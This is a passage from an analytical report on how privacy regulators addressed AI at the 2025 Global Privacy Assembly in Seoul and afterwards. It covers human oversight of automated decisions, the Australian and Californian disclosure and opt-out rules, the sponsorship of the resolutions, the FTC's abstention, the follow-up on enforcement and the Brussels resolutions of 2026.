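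The GPA's members concede much of this. They state that oversight is not an adequate remedy for a system that is badly designed, misapplied or fundamentally flawed, and that organisations must first decide whether to use AI for the task at all. They don't say how an organisation should recognise such a system, but under the EDPS's checklist, a system that often needs human intervention to work properly shouldn't be in use yet. If the housing overseer had to correct one recommendation in five, the agency should withdraw the system rather than hire more overseers.

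The members also concede that meaningful oversight of each decision may be impossible when a system makes too many decisions too quickly. They suggest that organisations in this position consider alternatives such as checking samples. If the agency sampled 10% of its 400 daily decisions, the overseer would have 12 minutes for each of 40 cases, which is enough for a proper check. But nobody would check the other 360, which would contain on average 18 of the day's 20 errors. The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect, and that it may miss errors affecting particular groups.

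This concession is hard to reconcile with the recital on fully automated decisions. Sampling may be a good way to supervise the system, but no human takes part in the 360 unsampled decisions. Under Article 22, those decisions would probably count as fully automated, so the agency would need a law that authorised them and provided suitable safeguards, but the members don't address this requirement.

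### The Australian and Californian rules

Two sets of binding rules on automated decisions are about to take effect, and they treat human involvement quite differently.

Australia's is a duty of disclosure. From 10 December 2026, organisations must explain certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making*, it binds government agencies as well as companies. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* sets out three conditions, all of which must apply:

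1. A computer program makes the decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation must then disclose the kinds of information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone and the kinds it helps a person make. The technology doesn't have to be AI. The regulator's September guidance includes even spreadsheets with automated formulas, although the Governance Institute of Australia wanted to limit the duty to programs that think, act or learn autonomously or on behalf of humans.

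The Australian disclosure duty still applies when a human signs off on a decision, if the program's output was a key factor in it. If the housing agency were in Australia, it would therefore have to disclose its system whether the overseer had 72 seconds or ten minutes. But the claimant would gain only information, because the new rules don't create a general right to human review.

California goes further for the decisions it covers. From 1 January 2027, according to Min, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must give notice beforehand, offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and explain the outcome. Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations* notes that these requirements also apply to systems already in use. The rules generally cover only mid-sized and large for-profit employers, according to the law firm Littler, so they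 would not apply to a public benefits agency.

These rules don't apply if a human is properly involved. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the test, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. The test resembles the resolution's considerations on knowledge and agency but has no explicit requirement on workload. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* warns that nominal review won't be enough.

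The exemption gives companies a reason to add human reviewers, and Littler suggests that employers consider doing so to avoid the requirements. That could improve decisions if the reviewers are good. But if a Californian employer gave one person 400 AI-scored job applications to review in an eight-hour day, the reviewer would have 72 seconds for each and would struggle to analyse the score and all other relevant information. The employer would probably still have to comply with the requirements. If it decided that its review qualified for the exemption and sent no notice, a rejected applicant might never learn that there was a score to challenge.

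## Where the regulators differed and what they did next

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the only member recorded as abstaining on the two AI resolutions. The note recording this at the end of each text gives no reason, and neither does the Future of Privacy Forum, which calls the votes quasi-unanimous. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called them unanimous in PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner Signs a Global Joint Statement on Privacy-protecting AI* (2025). Both descriptions can be right, because the Assembly's rules don't count abstentions and neither text records a vote against.

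The FTC's position may have been political. Privacy Laws & Business' *Global DPAs take a close look at AI in Korea* (2025) notes that the EU's authorities had long held that the GDPR's principles apply to AI and work well, while the Trump administration was shaping its own policy. The reason may instead have been legal. The United States had no general federal privacy law, so the FTC, as a consumer protection agency, may have been reluctant to declare that data protection law covers AI training. Nothing the FTC put on record in Seoul favors either explanation.

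The FTC's abstention matters mostly for enforcement, because many of the largest AI developers are American and the FTC would be a valuable partner in any joint investigation of them. It can still cooperate case by case, since abstaining doesn't reduce its powers.

### Who sponsored what

The sponsor lists are the other sign that the regulators differed. Korea, which hosted the meeting, co-sponsored the resolution on oversight but not the one on training. The UK sponsored neither. The table compares both lists with the signatories of the joint statement on AI, which twenty authorities signed the same week.

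| Sponsorship of the AI resolutions | Signed the joint statement | Did not sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, France, Hong Kong, Ireland | European Data Protection Supervisor, Ontario, Switzerland |
| Training only | Australia, Croatia, Italy, New Zealand | Bermuda, Georgia, Philippines |
| Oversight only | Korea | Argentina, British Columbia, Guernsey, Isle of Man |
| Neither | Finland, Germany, Luxembourg, Macao, Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | The rest of the membership |

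Not sponsoring a resolution does not necessarily mean disagreeing with it. More than 100 members sponsored neither text, and a small authority may lack the staff to help draft one. Neither text records a dissent from Korea or the UK. In Seoul, the UK's Information Commissioner, John Edwards, took a position very similar to that of the training resolution. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Global DPAs convene in Korea* (2025), Edwards pointed out that the UK had no AI-specific law and that its regulator had issued guidance on how existing data protection principles apply to AI.

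The table is better evidence against a split between strict and industry-friendly regulators. Ten of the twenty authorities that signed the innovation-minded joint statement had also sponsored the training resolution, including Australia's, which wrote the resolution.

### The joint statement of the twenty

The joint statement predates the Seoul meeting. France's data protection authority, CNIL, published the first version as *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025). The heads of the Korean, French, British, Irish and Australian authorities signed it on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fifteen more joined them at a ceremony in Seoul on 17 September. The commitments on legal bases, safeguards and legal certainty were unchanged.

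The Hong Kong announcement and CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025) both list twenty signatories. Some accounts list nineteen. One of these, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner New Zealand's *Joint statement on trustworthy data governance for AI*, omits the Netherlands.

Germany's regulator, the BfDI, reported signing a "joint declaration" in Seoul with the Korean and French authorities and other delegations. Its *Global Privacy Assembly* (2025) doesn't give the declaration's title, but the description fits and Germany is among the twenty, so this is almost certainly the same document. The BfDI's headline calls it an "agreement to regulate AI", which is too strong for a non-binding text.

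PCPD's *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025), the version signed in Seoul, differs from the training resolution most clearly on legal bases. The resolution requires a legal basis but does not name legitimate interests. The joint statement lists consent, contractual necessity, legitimate interest and "other legal justifications" as possible grounds for training. Its signatories want clear standards that take account of the AI's purpose, the kind of data, what people could reasonably expect and what the developer does to reduce the risks.

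This is more encouraging than the resolution for the developer who scraped a home-repair forum. It names the legal ground the developer would probably rely on, and it suggests that filtering and other protections could help make the training lawful. But it doesn't say that scraping the forum passes the test. The signatories promise only to work toward a shared understanding of lawful grounds "in our respective jurisdictions", so the same scraping could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

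The signatories want safeguards that are proportionate, based on scientific evidence, suited to the particular use and updated as the technology changes. A hospital's diagnostic model and a shop's product search would therefore not need the same protections. The resolution is more uniform and sets duties at every stage of training, though it also ties some of them to the level of risk.

The third subject is legal certainty. The signatories observe that citizens and businesses increasingly need clear answers, and they commit to reducing legal uncertainty and to securing "space for innovation" where AI depends on processing data. One tool they suggest is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The CNIL version adds that such tools must be consistent with privacy and data protection principles. A sandbox could therefore help a developer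 find out what the law requires, but the developer would still need a legal basis.

An authority can apply both texts, but they support different priorities. The resolution stresses that economic or political pressure to speed up AI must not weaken respect for privacy law, and it commits its sponsors to coordinated enforcement. The joint statement contains no commitment on enforcement. An authority with few spare staff could use the resolution to justify opening an investigation, or the statement to justify setting up a sandbox instead.

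Signatories also had their own reasons for signing. New Zealand's commissioner, Michael Webster, said that most popular AI systems are developed outside New Zealand, which makes working with other regulators more valuable to a small country. Hong Kong's commissioner linked the statement to the local government's plans to promote AI, though the commissioner's office had co-sponsored both resolutions.

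### What people said in Seoul

Haksoo Ko, the PIPC's chair, argued in the opening remarks that AI's success would depend on how well societies manage and minimise its side effects, the Maeil Business Newspaper reported. Chairing a panel later that day, Ko called for narrowing the gaps between countries' approaches to AI, with all stakeholders taking part. This is closer to the joint statement than to the training resolution, but one would expect a host to say it.

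The day before, Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, had announced plans to "rationalise" AI regulation. Privacy Laws & Business, citing The Chosun Daily, reported Lee's view that copyright should not apply to AI training. This put Ko in a difficult position at home, because the PIPC was hosting a debate about limits on training data while the president wanted fewer of them. Copyright and privacy are separate bodies of law, however, and Lee's remark doesn't explain why Korea stayed off the training resolution.

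The declaration that the PIPC issued with a council of Korean privacy officers fits this cooperative approach. Its 61 corporate signatories included Samsung Electronics, Hyundai Motors, Kia, Kakao, SK Telecom and LG Uplus. According to MLex, it sets out seven actions and emphasises managing privacy risks early, transparency and compliance with privacy law. The companies already had to comply with the law, so any improvement could come only from earlier risk management and transparency. All six companies named here are Korean, and their commitments have little effect on models trained in California.

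On the first open day, the journalist Wooyoung Lee (2025) reported in *AI oversight needs enforcement, not more principles, key privacy regulators say* that some regulators and experts were calling for concrete compliance mechanisms. They warned that separate national approaches couldn't keep up with powerful technology companies operating across borders. Three days later, the Assembly adopted eight principles on training and six considerations on oversight.

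Webster preferred prevention, saying that regulators would rather be the fence at the top of the cliff than the ambulance at the bottom (Privacy Laws & Business, *The fence at the top of the cliff*, 2025).

Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, sat on a panel about a more fundamental question, whether AI requires rethinking data protection law. The other speakers were two law professors and the chief privacy officer of the internet investor Prosus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Global Privacy Assembly* (2025) is an agenda and doesn't record what Kind argued. Her office was the lead sponsor of a resolution that is based on existing law, but she could still think that the law needs changing.

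The agenda also lists Edwards on a panel about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Meredith Whittaker had already warned in her keynote that agents threaten the protections of individual apps. She also warned that designers intend agents to act without explicit authorisation, even when they reach sensitive information.

Neither AI resolution directly addresses this problem. The resolution on training covers the data used to train a model, but an agent reads a user's messages after training. The resolution on oversight covers decisions about people, and an agent searching an inbox for a restaurant booking may not make any such decision.

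### Sandboxes and simpler law

The Future of Privacy Forum also noticed that the Seoul resolutions don't mention regulatory sandboxes or address the campaign to simplify digital regulation, although both subjects were common in debates about AI at the time.

Twenty authorities endorsed sandboxes in the joint statement two days before the meeting ended, so the silence on them wasn't for lack of interest. On 18 September, the data protection authorities of Catalonia and Brazil were due to sign an agreement on tools for developing trustworthy AI. Privacy Laws & Business reports that it covers technical support and shared experience on AI sandboxes, and that the Catalan authority has a method for assessing risks to fundamental rights. Two authorities can agree on such a project more easily than 140 can, particularly when some of the 140 may have no legal power to run a sandbox.

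The authorities' silence on simplifying privacy law is harder to explain. In Seoul, they agreed that existing law already covers AI training, but took no joint position on whether governments should loosen that law. Two months later, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. A regulator that opposed it could therefore cite the Seoul resolution to argue that privacy law applies to training, but not that the law's current wording should stay.

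### Whether the promised cooperation happened

In the training resolution, the members promised to coordinate enforcement on generative AI. Fourteen months later, the public record contains plenty of evidence of cooperation, but much less of coordinated enforcement.

The largest joint action was a statement on AI-generated images and videos that show identifiable people without their knowledge or consent. The European Data Protection Board announced on 23 February 2026 that its chair had signed it. Zero Day Diary's *EDPB backs global privacy statement on AI-generated imagery* (2026) reports that 61 authorities backed the statement and describes the harms as threats to privacy, dignity and safety.

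That is three times as many authorities as signed the joint statement in Seoul, though still fewer than half the number of GPA members. The February statement is about what users get out of a model, whereas the Seoul training resolution is mainly about what developers put into it. A fake nude image of a schoolteacher would be just as harmful if the developer had a legal basis for using every photograph in the training data. Both texts rest on the general principle that privacy law applies to generative AI, but that principle was already in the Assembly's 2023 resolution on generative AI, so the February statement didn't depend on anything adopted in Seoul.

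The best place to look for progress on enforcement is the update that Philippe Dufresne, the Assembly's chair, gave on the first eight months in office in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026). It lists four new subcommittees, a members-only web page, an external audit of the finances and the election of Guernsey's authority to a vacant committee seat, but doesn't mention AI. Dufresne calls it "just a snapshot", and regulators often keep investigations confidential, so joint cases may exist. But it would be odd to include the audit and leave out a major completed joint case against an AI developer.

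Other examples come closer to enforcement without quite being what the members promised:

- The Global Privacy Enforcement Network, a separate group of regulators, carried out a sweep on children's privacy, a coordinated check of how organisations behave. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) reports that it measured progress since a similar exercise a decade earlier. The sweep therefore continues a project that began long before Seoul, on a subject other than AI training.
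- In October 2026, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators called for responsible use of AI in health care. In OIPC BC's *Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026), they commit to coordinate enforcement, guidance and public education "to the extent possible". Three of these regulators had sponsored at least one Seoul text. But they passed the resolution at their own annual meeting, and it's another promise to coordinate.
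- The European Data Protection Board's planned action on automated recruitment decisions is real enforcement on a subject close to the oversight resolution, but the authorities will carry it out under EU law and through an EU body.

It is difficult to show that the Seoul meeting caused any of these actions, because the authorities already had channels for cooperation. Before the meeting, sixteen authorities had issued a joint statement on data scraping, which was shortlisted for one of the Assembly's 2025 awards. PCPD reported that the working group on enforcement cooperation held its own panel in Seoul with regulators from seven jurisdictions. The resolution gave these groups another reason to work on AI.

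The practical guidance on oversight that the members had promised is more likely to be a direct effect of the resolution. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2026 checklist closely resembles the resolution. But the same office published a report on oversight only days after the Seoul meeting, so it must have begun working on the subject before then. The resolution and the checklist probably both grew out of that work.

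### The Brussels meeting

The 48th meeting took place in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026. The members met in closed session for two days in a European Commission building. The open programme was part of the European congress of the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance. The IAPP also gave the Global Privacy Assembly financial support for the event.

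The members adopted resolutions on AI in education, agentic AI, privacy-enhancing technologies, and data protection in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing. CNIL's *AI and Education*, published on 3 December, sets out the education resolution's eleven principles and six commitments.

The Brussels principles have much in common with the eight that the members adopted for AI training. They include legal basis, limits on purpose, accuracy, security, transparency, accountability, privacy by design and individual rights, but data minimisation has no heading of its own. Impact assessments, which in Seoul were only an example of how to show accountability, are now a separate principle, as are automated decisions, the subject of the oversight resolution. The best interests of the child come first, and new principles cover who is responsible for what and contracts with suppliers.

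Most of these principles are decades old, so this overlap doesn't prove that the drafters worked from the Seoul texts. The clearest link is to the third Seoul resolution, on digital education. France's authority co-sponsored it and chairs the working group on digital education, whose priorities the new text reflects. UNICEF also launched a publication on data governance in educational technology at the Seoul meeting, so the resolution wasn't the only influence in that area.

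Exam supervision software, which Privacy Laws & Business discussed in connection with that launch, shows why schools may need their own rules. It can record video and sound, follow a pupil's movements and use AI to look for irregular behaviour. If it flagged a fourteen-year-old who kept looking away from the screen, the Seoul oversight resolution would require a teacher with enough time and authority to dismiss the flag. The Brussels headings cover questions that arise earlier, such as whether the software serves the child's interests and what the school's contract allows the supplier to do with the recording. They also cover the rights of parents and teachers, as well as the pupil's.

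In Seoul, the Assembly's members insisted that existing law already applies to AI training. In Brussels, they committed to emphasising the need for a legal framework on AI in education. The two positions are compatible, since a general law can apply to schools without specifying which products they should buy. But by taking the second position, the members admitted that applying general principles isn't always enough. The other five commitments concern awareness, guidelines, promotion, contact with other organisations and sharing knowledge, and none of them is a promise to coordinate enforcement.

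The 2026 resolution on privacy-enhancing technologies also returns to a subject raised in Seoul. These technologies let an organisation use data while exposing less of it. The 2025 training resolution had encouraged developers in passing to adopt them, naming pseudonymisation and anonymisation, though that doesn't establish that it led to the 2026 resolution.

CNIL names the resolution on agentic AI but doesn't describe its content. The open sessions in Seoul probably influenced the choice of subject more than the resolutions adopted there did. Whittaker's keynote and the panel with Edwards both dealt with agents, and *Reflections from the 47th Global Privacy Assembly in Seoul*, by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, describes agentic AI as a strong focus of the event.

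The Seoul approach to oversight is also hard to apply to agents. To book a trip, an agent might read a calendar, search an inbox, compare flights and pay within a minute. The agent saves little work if the user has to approve every step, but if the user approves only the payment, the agent will already have read the inbox without approval.
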